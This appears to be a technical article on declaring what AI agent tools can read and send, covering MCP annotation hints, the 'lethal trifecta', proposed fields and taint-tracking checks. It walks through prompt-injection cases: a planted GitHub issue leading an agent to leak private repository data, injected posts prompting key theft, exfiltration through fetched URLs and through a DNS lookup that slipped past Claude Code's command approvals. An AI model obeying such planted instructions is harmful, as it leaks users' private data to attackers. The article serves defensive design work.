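# Declaring what AI agents' tools can read and send, and computing risk from the declarations

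## Why a policy needs to be told what a tool can do

A capability declaration is metadata attached to a tool that an AI agent can call. It records what kinds of data the tool can read and where it can send data. Software that guards the agent can combine the declarations of all the tools in use and decide, before each action, whether to allow it, ask the user or refuse. Most work on such declarations dates from 2025 and 2026, and most of it concerns tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard.

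### Agents, tools and sessions

An agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as words. The model only produces text. To act, it requests a call to a tool, a function that ordinary software carries out, such as looking up the weather, opening a file or sending an email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a loop. The application sends the model the conversation so far and a list of the available tools. The model returns either a reply to the user or a request for a tool call. If it returns a request, the application makes the call, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model returns a final reply.

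The application, not the model, executes each tool call, so a policy in the application can block it. The danger comes from the conversation, which goes back to the model at every turn as a single string of text. A web page that the agent fetched in its second step is still part of the input when the model picks the recipient of an email in its ninth, and can influence that choice.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how applications find and call tools, so that a tool written once works in many applications. In the protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the application that runs the model, such as a chat program or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or over the internet, and one host can connect to many servers. Some organisations add a gateway, an intermediary through which all tool calls pass. By design, the full conversation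 stays with the host, and servers cannot see into one another. A GitHub server therefore cannot detect that the model has just read a stranger's email through a different server. Only the host or such a gateway can detect which tools are being used together.

A session is the series of model turns and tool calls that share one context, so anything the model reads early can influence any later call. The host maintains the session. MCP also had a narrower, technical kind of session until July 2026, when the protocol's maintainers removed it and made every request self-contained (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

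When a host requests a server's list of tools, the server returns a definition of each one. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that a definition contains a name, a plain-language description, an input schema (a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts) and some optional fields, including annotations where the server can describe how the tool behaves. Its example tool, `get_weather`, takes one argument, a city name or zip code. The model uses these definitions to choose which tool to call.

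### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

A model that receives everything as one string cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions in a document. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing instructions in content the model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives the example of a web page with a line claiming that the user wants private data emailed to a certain address. An agent asked to summarise the page may well send the email, but models do not behave the same way every time, and developers can lower the odds with training and filters. Willison doubts that lower odds are enough. Vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, which he considers inadequate by the standards of web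 security because an attacker can keep trying.

Willison therefore looks at what the agent can do once an attack has succeeded. Data theft needs three capabilities. A private read (P) returns data that the user or organisation considers confidential, such as files on a laptop. An untrusted read (U) returns content that someone outside the user's control could have written, such as posts from a social network. An external send (E) passes data to a destination outside the system the user controls, for example by email. Willison calls the combination of all three in one agent the lethal trifecta. The attacker needs U to reach the model, P to have something worth stealing, and E to get the stolen data out.

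One tool can have several of these capabilities. A tool that reads email has both P and U, because an inbox is private and anyone who knows the address can write to it. The trifecta covers only data theft, so it leaves out an injected instruction to delete files, which does its damage without sending anything.

### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows the three capabilities in a product many developers were using. GitHub stores programmers' code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can file an issue, usually a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read and write the repositories of the user's account.

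The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one. They filed an issue on the public repository with instructions for any agent that read it. Then, as the user, they asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, pulled data from the private repositories, and put it into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone could see it. The pull request revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

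This was a demonstration on repositories built for the purpose, and no real user lost anything. Every tool in it worked as designed. Invariant Labs stress that the server's code contained no flaw and that GitHub alone could not fix the problem with a patch. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reports that the attack used no bug, since the server worked on the user's account and could access whatever the user could. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

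Reading issues, reading a private repository and opening a pull request are all routine work for a coding agent. The risk came from doing all three in one session. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol made the same point in a March 2026 post, calling the risk "a property of the session, not of any single server". They give the example of a tool that searches email, which can't be judged safe or dangerous without knowing which other tools the agent has.

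GitHub's server supplied all three capabilities by itself, but they can also come from servers built by unrelated developers. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, describe a user who asks for the latest social media posts about a conference. The agent retrieves the posts with a social media tool, and one of them contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, using a file tool to open a configuration file that holds the user's access keys and an email tool to send the contents to the attacker. The researchers assume throughout that each component is secure in isolation. They examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers, sorted them into classes that correspond to U, P and E, and judged 1,062 of the tools and 370 of the servers exploitable in attacks of this kind.

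To remedy the GitHub case, Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. The rule is sound, but whoever writes it has to list by hand which of the server's tools act on repositories. That is feasible for one well-known server. A host that accepts any server will have to handle tools its developers have never seen, so it needs another way to get this information.

### What names and schemas leave out

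A tool's name and arguments may not show a policy what kind of information the tool returns. Costa and colleagues contrast a tool that searches a corporate database, which returns confidential and trusted information, with one that searches the public web, which returns public and untrusted information. Both could be called `search` and take a single text argument. The MCP specification warns hosts to expect such collisions, because a name identifies a tool only within its own server. Since July 2026, each request over the web has also carried the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorise calls without opening the message. A gateway that relied on the name alone would treat the two searches alike.

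A tool's output schema doesn't show whether its data is confidential either. The specification gives the example of `list_users`, which returns each user's identifier, name and email address as text. The list could be a public staff directory or a confidential customer file.

External sends are the hardest capability to spot, because a tool that seems only to read may also send. The Model Context Protocol's *Fetch MCP Server* offers a tool, `fetch`, which is described in one line as fetching a URL (a web address) and extracting its contents as text. Its arguments are the address, a maximum length, a starting position and a switch for unconverted output. A reader can guess from this definition that the tool returns text written by strangers, but nothing in it mentions sending. Yet the tool must send the address to the site that hosts the page, and the address can include private data. OpenAI's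 *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker persuades the model to request an address on the attacker's own site with a private value at the end. The site logs the request, as websites commonly do, so the attacker can read the value there even if the returned page is blank.

So `fetch` has both U and E, because it can bring in the attacker's instructions and send the data out. Combining it with any tool that has P completes the trifecta.

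How much a fetch tool can leak depends on code that its input schema does not describe. OpenAI's agents load an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already recorded that exact address on the public web; otherwise the agent looks for another site or the user sees a warning. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns of data theft wherever untrusted input meets sensitive data, and says the tool can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. Both measures narrow what the tool can send, but the input schema would show an address argument in either case. They are also hard to get right. Willison (2026) reported in July that a researcher had found a way around Anthropic's restriction, and the company has since fixed the flaw.

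Even people who know their tools well can misjudge what those tools can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its developers required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for `ping`, which tests whether a machine is reachable. Before `ping` contacts a machine, the computer looks up the machine's name, and that lookup can go to a server an attacker controls. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out inside a name for `ping` to look up.

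### Sources, sinks, labels and taint

Computer security already had an approach to this problem called information-flow control, a set of rules for tracking labelled data through a system and restricting where it may go. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) credits the use of such labels to work by Denning in 1976 and by Sabelfeld and Myers in 2003. The older and more familiar alternative is access control, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likens to a gate. It allows or refuses the agent's request to open something, but doesn't restrict where the contents go afterwards. In the GitHub demonstration, access control would have correctly allowed every step, since the user had the right to read the private repositories and to open a pull request on the public one.

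A source is a tool through which data enters the session, and a sink is a tool through which data leaves it. `fetch` is both. A label is a mark on a tool or a piece of data, such as "private" or "untrusted". Taint is the accumulated labels of everything the session has read. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes the basic check as comparing the source's labels with the sink's before any transfer.

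Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies this to the GitHub attack. The issue comes from a public repository, so reading it marks the session "untrusted". Reading the private repository adds the mark "private". The session keeps both marks, and the policy forbids an agent in that state from posting to a public channel. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, never collects both marks and can finish its task without interruption.

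Labels have to accumulate because nobody can yet determine which part of a model's input produced a given part of its output. For now, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, one can only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. This assumption is cautious, but in a long session every piece of data may end up with every label, and the labels then no longer distinguish one piece from another.

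In this scheme, a tool with P is a source of private data, a tool with U is a source of untrusted data, and a tool with E is a sink. If a tool declares which of the three it has, the host can work out before a call which marks the result may add to the session and whether the call could let data escape. The policy determines how the marks combine into a decision.

### Declaration, permission and enforcement

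A declaration describes what a tool can do. A permission sets out what a user or organisation allows it to do. Enforcement is whatever stops it from doing more. For `fetch`, an accurate declaration would record that the tool returns text from strangers and can send data to any site. A company might permit its use on two documentation sites only. Enforcement would then be a piece of software, in the tool or on the network, that rejects requests to all other sites. Anthropic's fetch tool has a setting of this sort: the developer lists the allowed domains, and a request to any other domain returns an error. (MCP uses "capability" in a different sense as well. A server that declares the `tools` capability has announced only that it offers tools.)

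People easily confuse declarations, permissions and enforcement. A permission that exists only as an instruction to the model is not enforced, because a prompt injection can make the model ignore it. A network block works whether or not the tool declares anything. The MCP maintainers say their own annotations "aren't enforcement" and that anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data should use network controls or a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the tool can reach.

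*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assigns enforcement to a reference monitor, a component outside the model that permits or rejects each action and that no action can bypass. The host is a natural place for the monitor because it already executes the calls. To enforce a rule that refuses every external send once the session contains both private and untrusted data, the monitor needs information about which tools read such data and which ones send data externally. Tool declarations provide that information, so an error in a declaration can cause a wrong decision. For example, if the declaration for `fetch` omits E, the monitor will let `fetch` send the data out, even if the monitor itself works correctly.

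## The fields in which tools declare what they do

MCP has four yes/no fields that describe a tool's behaviour. Three concern changes the tool makes, such as deleting a file, and one concerns whether it deals with the outside world. None corresponds exactly to P, U or E, and there is no field for declaring that `fetch` can send data out.

### MCP's four hints

The fields arrived in the protocol's revision of March 2025. The Model Context Protocol's schema, which defines the format of its messages, labels them hints because nothing guarantees that they describe the tool faithfully. An author may leave any of them out, and then a default value applies. (A fifth annotation, `title`, is only a display name.)

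`readOnlyHint` is true if the tool does not modify its environment, and it defaults to false. Hosts use it mainly to decide when to interrupt the user. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that Copilot in VS Code runs read-only tools without asking and shows a confirmation dialog for all others. ChatGPT's developer mode puts a "READ" or "WRITE" badge on each tool. Claude Code runs read-only tools in parallel, since two reads can't overwrite each other's work. About 17% of users of GitHub's MCP server turn on a mode that offers only read-only tools.

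`destructiveHint` is true if the tool may delete or overwrite things and false if it only adds them. The default is true. When the field is true, a host can warn the user, for instance by listing the files an agent is about to delete. `idempotentHint` is true if repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect, and its default is false. After a network failure, a host can safely retry renaming a calendar entry but not sending an email, because only the renaming is idempotent. Both fields apply only to tools that are not read-only.

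`openWorldHint` is true if the tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities and false if its domain is closed. The default is true. The schema gives a web search tool as an example of an open domain and a memory tool as an example of a closed one. In their March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers suggest that after a call to an open-world tool, the host examine the output for untrusted content and flag that the session has crossed a trust boundary.

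A tool with no annotations is assumed to be able to change or destroy things, do further damage if called again, and reach anywhere. Because these are the worst-case defaults, an annotation can only make a tool look safer. The maintainers advise authors to set `readOnlyHint` to true on read-only tools, `destructiveHint` to false on tools that only add, and `openWorldHint` to false on tools with a closed domain. Users then see fewer prompts, which benefits dishonest authors as well as honest ones. The specification therefore requires hosts to distrust annotations from any server they have no other reason to trust.

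The revision of 28 July 2026 rebuilt much of the protocol but did not change the annotation hints. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* covers the removal of sessions, new request headers and looser rules for input schemas, but has no entry on the hints. The maintainers have deliberately kept the set of hints small. When contributors proposed a `taskHint`, the maintainers moved it to a different part of the tool definition, reasoning that how a tool should run isn't really a fact about its behaviour.

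### Where the hints miss P, U and E

No hint covers P. `readOnlyHint` describes a tool's effect on its environment, not whose data the tool returns. The maintainers' post gives an example of a policy engine rule that needs this information: "open-world tools are blocked in sessions that have accessed private data". The rule would have stopped the GitHub attack, provided the tool that opens pull requests counted as open-world. A host can use a hint to identify open-world tools, but it has to find out some other way which tools access private data.

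`openWorldHint` merges U and E. A tool that retrieves the news and a tool that posts to a forum are both open-world, though the news tool can only bring an attacker's text in and the forum tool can only carry data out. Dumbris considers these two fundamentally different risks. The difference matters to a host that tracks taint, because the harm a tool can do depends on when it is called. A tool with only U can do a great deal of harm as the first call of a session but does little as the last, and the reverse is true of a tool with only E.

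Authors also disagree about what counts as external. The maintainers concede that the word might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs. Outreach, which sells software to sales teams, reports in *Tool Annotations* that it sets `openWorldHint` to true on all its MCP tools because they contact Outreach's own backend. On that reading, almost any online service would mark all its tools as open-world, and the hint would no longer distinguish one tool from another. PAIML's *Type-Safe Tool Annotations*, a lesson for programmers who write MCP servers in Rust, instead treats the hint as a warning that a tool may have rate limits, costs or unpredictable latency. That warning is useful but unrelated to data theft. The schema's wording is loose enough to permit both interpretations.

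Some read-only tools can leak data. `fetch` modifies nothing, so an honest author marks it read-only, yet the address it requests can carry private data to an attacker's site. The Model Context Protocol's specification recommends that hosts show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". The maintainers' example of what `readOnlyHint` is for is skipping the dialog for read-only tools, which is hard to do while following that advice. If a host skips the dialog, the user loses the only chance to notice a password in a web address.

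### Seven tools in both vocabularies

The table below labels seven common tools, first with MCP's hints and then with P, U and E. The labels are for the general form of each tool: `search_mail` searches the user's own mailbox, `read_file` opens any file on the laptop, `web_fetch` requests any public address, `post_comment` writes on a public page, `send_email` writes to any recipient, and `run_shell` executes any command on a machine with internet access. A dash marks a hint that has no meaning because the tool is read-only.

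| Tool | readOnly | destructive | idempotent | openWorld | P | U | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_mail` | true | – | – | unclear | yes | yes | no |
| `read_file` | true | – | – | false | yes | yes | no |
| `web_fetch` | true | – | – | true | no | yes | yes |
| `post_comment` | false | false | false | true | no | no | yes |
| `send_email` | false | false | false | true | no | no | yes |
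| `run_shell` | false | true | false | true | yes | yes | yes |
| `calculator` | true | – | – | false | no | no | no |

Some cells require judgement. `read_file` has U because a file on the user's disk may have come from somewhere else, as in the attack on Claude Code that began with instructions in a code file. Its domain is closed if the disk is treated as a fixed collection, but MCP's official filesystem server leaves `openWorldHint` unset, so the tool is open-world by default, according to *Request*, an issue filed about that server. The server does mark `read_file` as read-only. Developers can avoid such gaps by setting every hint explicitly. *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026) added explicit values for all four hints to each of the 18 tools in the protocol's demonstration server, only one of which had carried any before.

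`read_file` and `calculator` have identical hints. Both are marked read-only with a closed domain, the safest description MCP can express, even though `read_file` can open the file with the user's passwords. `search_mail` has the same hints as `calculator` if its author regards a mailbox as a closed collection. If the author reasons as Outreach does, it has the same hints as `web_fetch`, which returns public pages. Neither set of hints shows that `search_mail` returns private messages.

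Four of the seven tools are read-only, so a host that requires confirmation only for the other three runs them without asking the user. Two of these read-only tools, `search_mail` and `web_fetch`, are enough to steal data. An email from a stranger can instruct the agent to find secrets in the mailbox and send them out as part of a web address. The user sees no confirmation prompt, even though every tool's label is accurate.

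An honest label on `run_shell`, the most dangerous tool in the table, has exactly the same four values as MCP's defaults. A host therefore cannot distinguish a correctly labeled `run_shell` from a calculator whose author declared nothing.

Developers who try to compute the trifecta from the hints run into these problems. *Deep Dive* (Dumbris, 2026) describes how MCPProxy, a gateway for MCP tools, could watch for the trifecta in a session. Tools that are not read-only would count as access to private data, open-world tools as exposure to untrusted content, and open-world tools that write as external communication. With the table's labels, a session with only `post_comment` would set off the alarm for all three, although the tool can only send. A session with `search_mail` and `web_fetch` has the whole trifecta, but it would register untrusted content at most and raise no alarm. A better formula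 using the existing fields wouldn't help, because any formula gives the same result for two tools with the same hints.

A tool that deletes local files has none of the three capabilities P, U and E, but users still want a warning before it runs. The present hints capture this distinction, so fields for the trifecta would have to supplement them rather than replace them. P, U and E also would not distinguish `post_comment` from `send_email`, although a comment is visible to everyone and an email might go to the user's own colleague. A declaration would have to name the destination to separate the two.

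### Proposals for new fields

Developers saw the gap early. The maintainers' post quotes a reader of Simon Willison's newsletter who wanted every tool to carry metadata such as `reads_private_data`, `sees_untrusted_content` and `can_exfiltrate`, which correspond to P, U and E. The reader also wanted the software running the agent to prevent all three from combining in one tainted sequence of calls.

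According to Dumbris, discussion 2382 on the protocol's repository, from March 2026, came close to this. It proposed a `sensitiveHint` for tools that access or return sensitive data such as credentials, personal details or financial records, and an `egressHint` for tools that can send data outside the system, such as by email or file upload. A third field, `reversibleHint`, would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently. With the first two fields, a host could read P and E directly. It would still have to infer U from `openWorldHint`, which would remain true even for a tool that only sends data.

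The word "sensitive" can describe either an operation or the data it returns. In February 2025, *[proposal] Add sensitive flag for the Tool* (2025) proposed a flag with almost the same name to force explicit confirmation of sensitive operations. A bank transfer is sensitive in that sense but returns nothing secret, while searching medical records is harmless as an operation but returns a lot of secret data. A field with this name needs a definition that picks one meaning, or authors will fill it in both ways.

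Formal changes to MCP go through numbered documents called Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). A proposal becomes a draft once a sponsor among the maintainers takes it on. In March 2026 five SEPs on annotations or closely related features were open:

- SEP-1984, a comprehensive set of tool annotations for governance and user experience, was a draft.
- SEP-1913, on trust and sensitivity, was also a draft. It is concerned largely with labels on the data that tools return.
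- SEP-1560 (`secretHint`), SEP-1561 (`unsafeOutputHint`) and SEP-1487 (`trustedHint`) had no sponsor. Going by their names, `secretHint` would cover part of P and `unsafeOutputHint` part of U.

None of the five proposals is part of the protocol. The Model Context Protocol's index of SEPs did not list any of them as accepted or final in late November 2026. Over the same period, the maintainers did finalise other proposals: extensions for long-running tasks, skills and events, and the changes that removed sessions.

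### The Interest Group and its five questions

The maintainers thought that reviewing the proposals one at a time would miss how the fields interact, so contributors formed a Tool Annotations Interest Group. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, names Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI as facilitators and lists participants from Microsoft, Cloudflare and Nordstrom. The group's job is to collect use cases, evaluate the existing and proposed hints, and make recommendations, but it can't change the specification. Its initial agenda, which the charter says is not exhaustive, includes SEP-1984 and SEP-1913 but none of the three proposals without a sponsor.

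The group has little visible output. Its repository for experiments held 37 kilobytes in June, three months after it was created (Ecosyste.ms, *experimental-ext-tool-annotations*, 2026). A participant offered a Python implementation of SEP-1913 (kapil8811, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*), but both the implementation and the proposal, which someone else wrote, are still drafts.

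The maintainers gave the group five questions to ask of any new field, and called the list tentative. Applying the questions to `sensitiveHint` and `egressHint` shows why fields for P and E are attractive and why they are hard to standardise.

Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early draft of what became SEP-1984 because it was not clear to him what a host would do differently. That question is easy to answer for the two hints. After a call to a tool with `sensitiveHint`, the host marks the session private. Before a call to a tool with `egressHint`, it checks the session's marks and decides whether to allow the call, ask the user or refuse.

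Some fields are useful only if the host trusts the server that sets them. `title` isn't one of them, since a false value only produces a bad display name. `readOnlyHint` is worthless from an untrusted server, because nobody should skip a confirmation based on an unverified claim. An `egressHint` set to false is worthless for the same reason, but one set to true is useful from any server, since few authors would pretend that their tool is more dangerous than it is.

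Every MCP tool definition has a spare field, `_meta`, in which developers can store whatever they like under keys such as `com.example/my-field`. A company that runs both the host and the servers could put P and E there today, and the maintainers recommend trying out new fields this way before writing a proposal. But an off-the-shelf host ignores keys it wasn't programmed to read, so private keys don't help when users combine servers from unrelated developers, which is when the trifecta arises.

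The new hints do best on the question of whether a hint helps a host reason about combinations of tools. `destructiveHint` is informative about a tool on its own, but `egressHint` is of little use unless the host also considers what the session has already read.

The maintainers distinguish hints from contracts. By their test, a field needs to be a contract if it is useful only when it is true. Contracts, in their view, belong in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime, where software can enforce them. Read strictly, this test rules out `egressHint` as a hint, because a rule against leaks works only if the tools that can leak are labelled correctly. It also rules out `readOnlyHint`, which has been in the protocol since 2025. The maintainers offer a milder version, that hints work best when they remain useful even if some servers get them wrong. `egressHint` can meet that standard.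 If most of a user's tools carry an accurate one, the host can ask about a handful of calls instead of all of them, and the wrong labels leave the user no worse off than under today's read-only rule, which already lets `web_fetch` through.

A host can also enforce such a hint for servers that run on the user's own machine. If a tool declares that it sends nothing, the host can run its server in a sandbox without network access. If the declaration is false, the tool fails and no data leaks. The host can't do this for a remote server, because the data has already left the user's machine by the time the call arrives.

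### Chrome's hint for untrusted content

Browser developers have already introduced a field for U in WebMCP, a JavaScript interface through which a web page can offer tools to an AI agent in the browser. An agent in a web shop could, for example, call a search function instead of guessing where to click. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft with editors from Microsoft and Google, and is not on the path to becoming an official web standard. Google has opened a public trial that starts with Chrome 149. Its announcement of the trial, *Intent to Experiment*, recorded no signal of support or opposition from the developers of Gecko and WebKit, the engines of Firefox and Safari.

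Chrome's security guidance (2026), last updated in September, recommends three hints to website developers. `readOnlyHint` is for tools that don't change state, much as in MCP. `consequentialHint` is for significant or irreversible actions, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask first. `untrustedContentHint` is for tools that return content from users or external sources. Chromium (2026), the open-source project behind the browser, defines this last hint as a hint that the output "may contain untrusted content".

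Malicious instructions usually come from visitors to an honest site. Search Engine Journal quotes the Chrome team's term for this, "contaminated output", and gives the example of a shop's tool that returns product reviews, one of which contains an instruction for the agent. Trusting the shop doesn't help, but its developers know which of their tools return text that customers wrote, so they can set `untrustedContentHint` accordingly. MCP's `openWorldHint` would be a poor substitute, because most people would consider a shop's review database a closed collection, even though strangers wrote everything in it.

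Chrome's guidance on what an agent should do with the hint is less satisfactory. It suggests that developers mention the hint in the model's standing instructions and "spotlight" the output, which means marking it so that the model can recognise it as data. One way is to encode the text in base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits that the model has to decode first. Such measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but the model still makes the decision. A host could make better use of the same flag. The MCP maintainers describe how a hypothetical `seesUntrustedData` annotation would let the host treat the session as tainted once the tool has run and tighten approvals from then on, however the model interprets the text.

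WebMCP has no hint for P or E. The Chrome team warns that a read-only tool such as `getFavoriteProducts` can reveal information about a user, and offers a permission setting called `exposedTo` as the remedy. A site uses it to list the other sites that may use the tool, and the list is empty by default. This protects the user's data from other websites, but it doesn't protect data that the agent brings from elsewhere. An agent that calls a site's tool passes the arguments to code that the site controls, so every WebMCP tool sends data externally, at least to that site. Perhaps nobody has proposed a flag for this in the guidance because it would be true for every tool. A host that tracks taint should set E for every WebMCP tool itself.

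### How much detail a declaration should have

The Interest Group's charter leaves open whether MCP needs "a few well-defined hints" or a richer vocabulary that others can extend. More detail lets a host make finer decisions, but supplying each kind of detail requires something different from the tool's author.

Yes/no flags require the least work. An author can answer three questions about a tool in a minute, and every host can interpret the answers. However, a flag has to cover the worst thing the tool can do. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) gives the example of a `manage_files` tool that must be marked destructive even though many of its calls only read, and proposes that hosts be able to request annotations for a particular call. Because some flags depend on others, authors can also make mistakes such as marking a tool both read-only and destructive. StackOne, a company that connects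 agents to business software, avoids this by having authors fill in a single `effects` field, described in *MCP Tool Annotations* (StackOne, 2026). The field records, for example, whether an action reads or writes, and the company's software derives the MCP hints from it. This makes the hints consistent but can't add anything about private data, because authors haven't entered any information about it.

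Levels such as public, internal and confidential would let a host send internal data to an internal channel while keeping it off the web. But a server's author, who fills in the field once for all customers, would usually have to guess the level. `list_users` may return a public staff directory at one company and a confidential customer file at another, and the two companies may also mean different things by "internal". Levels therefore suit organisations that run their own servers, or whose administrators label the tools they install.

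Tool authors know which machines their code contacts. If Outreach named its own backend instead of setting `openWorldHint`, each customer could decide whether that backend counts as external, and the dispute over what "open world" means would disappear. For `web_fetch` and `send_email`, the destination varies from call to call, so the declaration would have to identify the argument that contains it. The host could then check that argument against a list of approved sites or recipients.

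The July 2026 revision of MCP has a similar-looking field, `x-mcp-header`, whose purpose is to route requests. A tool's author can use it to have one of the tool's arguments copied into a header of the web request, alongside the tool's name. The specification's example is the region in which a database query should run. Using the field doesn't declare that the argument is a destination. The field is also awkward for destinations because it accepts only single values, not a list of recipients, and the specification advises against using it for personal information, which would include most email addresses.

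Names can also be too coarse. In the GitHub attack, the private repositories and the public pull request were on the same service, so a declaration that named only GitHub would have shown data moving from GitHub to GitHub. To reveal the leak, the destination would have to include the repository and whether it is public. An author can name the argument that contains the repository, but a declaration written in advance can't reliably state whether the repository is public, because that can change.

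Open-ended tags let authors express anything, and the `_meta` field already permits them. MCP also has optional extensions, and since July 2026 hosts and servers have had a standard field for listing the ones they support. A tag is easy to write, but it is useless until enough hosts interpret it the same way, and reaching that agreement takes a lot of effort.

For servers from unrelated developers, it seems reasonable to ask for flags for U and E and the name of the argument that contains a destination, but no more. These describe the tool's code and who can write the content it returns, and they vary little from one customer to the next. P is harder to declare because confidentiality depends on the customer. An author can declare at most that a tool returns data from the user's own account, and a host would have to treat all such data as private until someone in the organisation decides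 otherwise.

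## Computing the risk of a session from declarations

Even if every tool accurately declares P, U and E, a host needs a rule that turns the declarations into a decision. Let c(t) be the set of capabilities that tool t declares, so c(`web_fetch`) is {U, E} and c(`calculator`) is empty. A host can combine these sets once, before the session starts, or track them as the agent calls tools.

### The static check and the running check

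The static check takes the union of c(t) over all tools available to the agent. If the union contains P, U and E, the host refuses to start a session with that set of tools. The check has to cover the whole set because checking pairs can miss the trifecta. For example, a file reader with P, a news reader with U and a mail sender with E pass every pairwise check, even though the three together have P, U and E. Adding a tool can't make a refused set pass, so someone has to remove a tool or restrict what it can do.

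The running check keeps a state S, which starts empty:

1. Before a call to a tool with E, the host looks at S. If S contains both P and U, the host refuses the call or asks the user.
2. After any tool returns, the host adds to S whichever of P and U the tool declares.
3. Nothing leaves S until the session ends.

The host doesn't need to keep E in S, because a message can only carry what the session had read before the agent sent it. An agent that posts a public comment and then reads the user's mail has used all three capabilities, but the comment can't contain the mail. P and U have to stay in S because the text they stand for stays in the model's input. If the agent makes a folder public, everything it later saves there becomes public, so from then on the saving tool needs E too.

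If a set of tools passes the static check, the running check will never stop a session that uses it, because the set lacks one of the three capabilities. The running check is useful for sets that the static check refuses. It lets an agent use those tools in a harmless order, but it may refuse partway through a task.

Some tools read and send in a single call. A shell command can open a key file and upload it without the contents passing through the model, so S might not contain P yet when the host tests the call. The test must therefore count a tool's own P if the tool can send what it has just read. It usually doesn't need to count the tool's own U. For example, `web_fetch` sends the address before the page comes back, so the page can't have influenced the address. If S = {P}, the host can allow one fetch, but S then becomes {P, U} and the host has to stop the next one.

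A tool's own U does count if the tool acts on what it reads before it finishes. Examples are a shell command that downloads and runs a script, and a browsing tool whose own model chooses the next page to open. `run_shell` with its general label meets both conditions, so a host would have to stop its first call in an empty session. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) vets tools before any agent can use them, and one of its example rules rejects any tool that combines shell execution with network access.

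Starting with an empty state is also an assumption, because the user may paste a confidential contract or a stranger's email into the first message. Girrens and Wang (2026) also point out in *SPA* that tool names and descriptions usually enter the model's input before any call. A host connected to a server it doesn't trust therefore has reason to start with U.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) combines a static check before the session with a dynamic check during it, using four levels of confidentiality from Public to Restricted. Before the session, the software takes the highest level that any tool handles. If that level is Confidential or above and any tool can send data outside, it refuses the set of tools. During the session, it records the level of the data the agent actually opens, and a forbidden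 send ends the session. In a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies, the more permissive of two static modes refused 42.5% of policy pairs and 60.5% of triples. These percentages depend on how many of the catalogue's policies fall at each level.

A strict static check leaves little for the running check to do, as one of the paper's worked examples shows. An agent queries a database for salaries, and when it then tries to upload a file to the cloud, the software revokes the session. But the database tool is rated Confidential and the upload tool sends data outside, so the paper's own static rules would have prevented the session from starting. The running check is still needed when a tool opens something more sensitive than its declaration covers.

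### The GitHub attack, call by call

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) lists the tools involved in the GitHub attack. After reading the planted issue, the agent lists the user's repositories, opens their README files and writes what it finds into the public repository.

The static check takes the union of the four tools' labels, gets {P, U, E} and refuses before the first call. The table shows the running check with two kinds of label. In the third column, each tool has one fixed label that covers every repository it could open. In the last column, the label depends on the repository the call reads.

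| Call | Fixed label | S after the call, fixed labels | S after the call, labels by repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | empty | empty |
| `list_issues`, public repository | P, U | {P, U} | {U} |
| `list_repositories` | P | {P, U} | {P, U} |
| `get_file_contents`, private repository | P, U | {P, U} | {P, U} |
| `create_or_update_file`, public repository | E | call refused | call refused |

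Both versions stop the attack at the last call, but they differ when nobody has planted anything. Suppose an agent reads an issue, reads some files in the same public repository and commits a fix. With fixed labels, S is {P, U} after the first call, so the host stops the commit just as it stopped the attack. With labels by repository, S never grows beyond {U}, so the host allows the commit. On this server, fixed labels make the running check little better than the static one, since the agent can't write anything once it has read an issue.

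### A leak with no attacker

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts with three tools, `list_events`, `update_event` and `send_email`. The user enters an "STD treatment appointment" for noon the next day. The agent finds that it clashes with a work meeting with Bob and offers to move the meeting to 3 PM, and the user agrees. The agent then notifies the colleagues by email and mentions the appointment. The model included a detail that it should have left out, without any attack on the agent.

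Neither basic check would prevent this. `list_events` has P, but it doesn't have U if only the user and colleagues can write to the calendar. The union over the three tools is {P, E}, so the static check passes. When the agent calls `send_email`, S is {P}, so the running check also passes. If strangers could put invitations in the calendar, `list_events` would also have U, and both checks would happen to stop the email.

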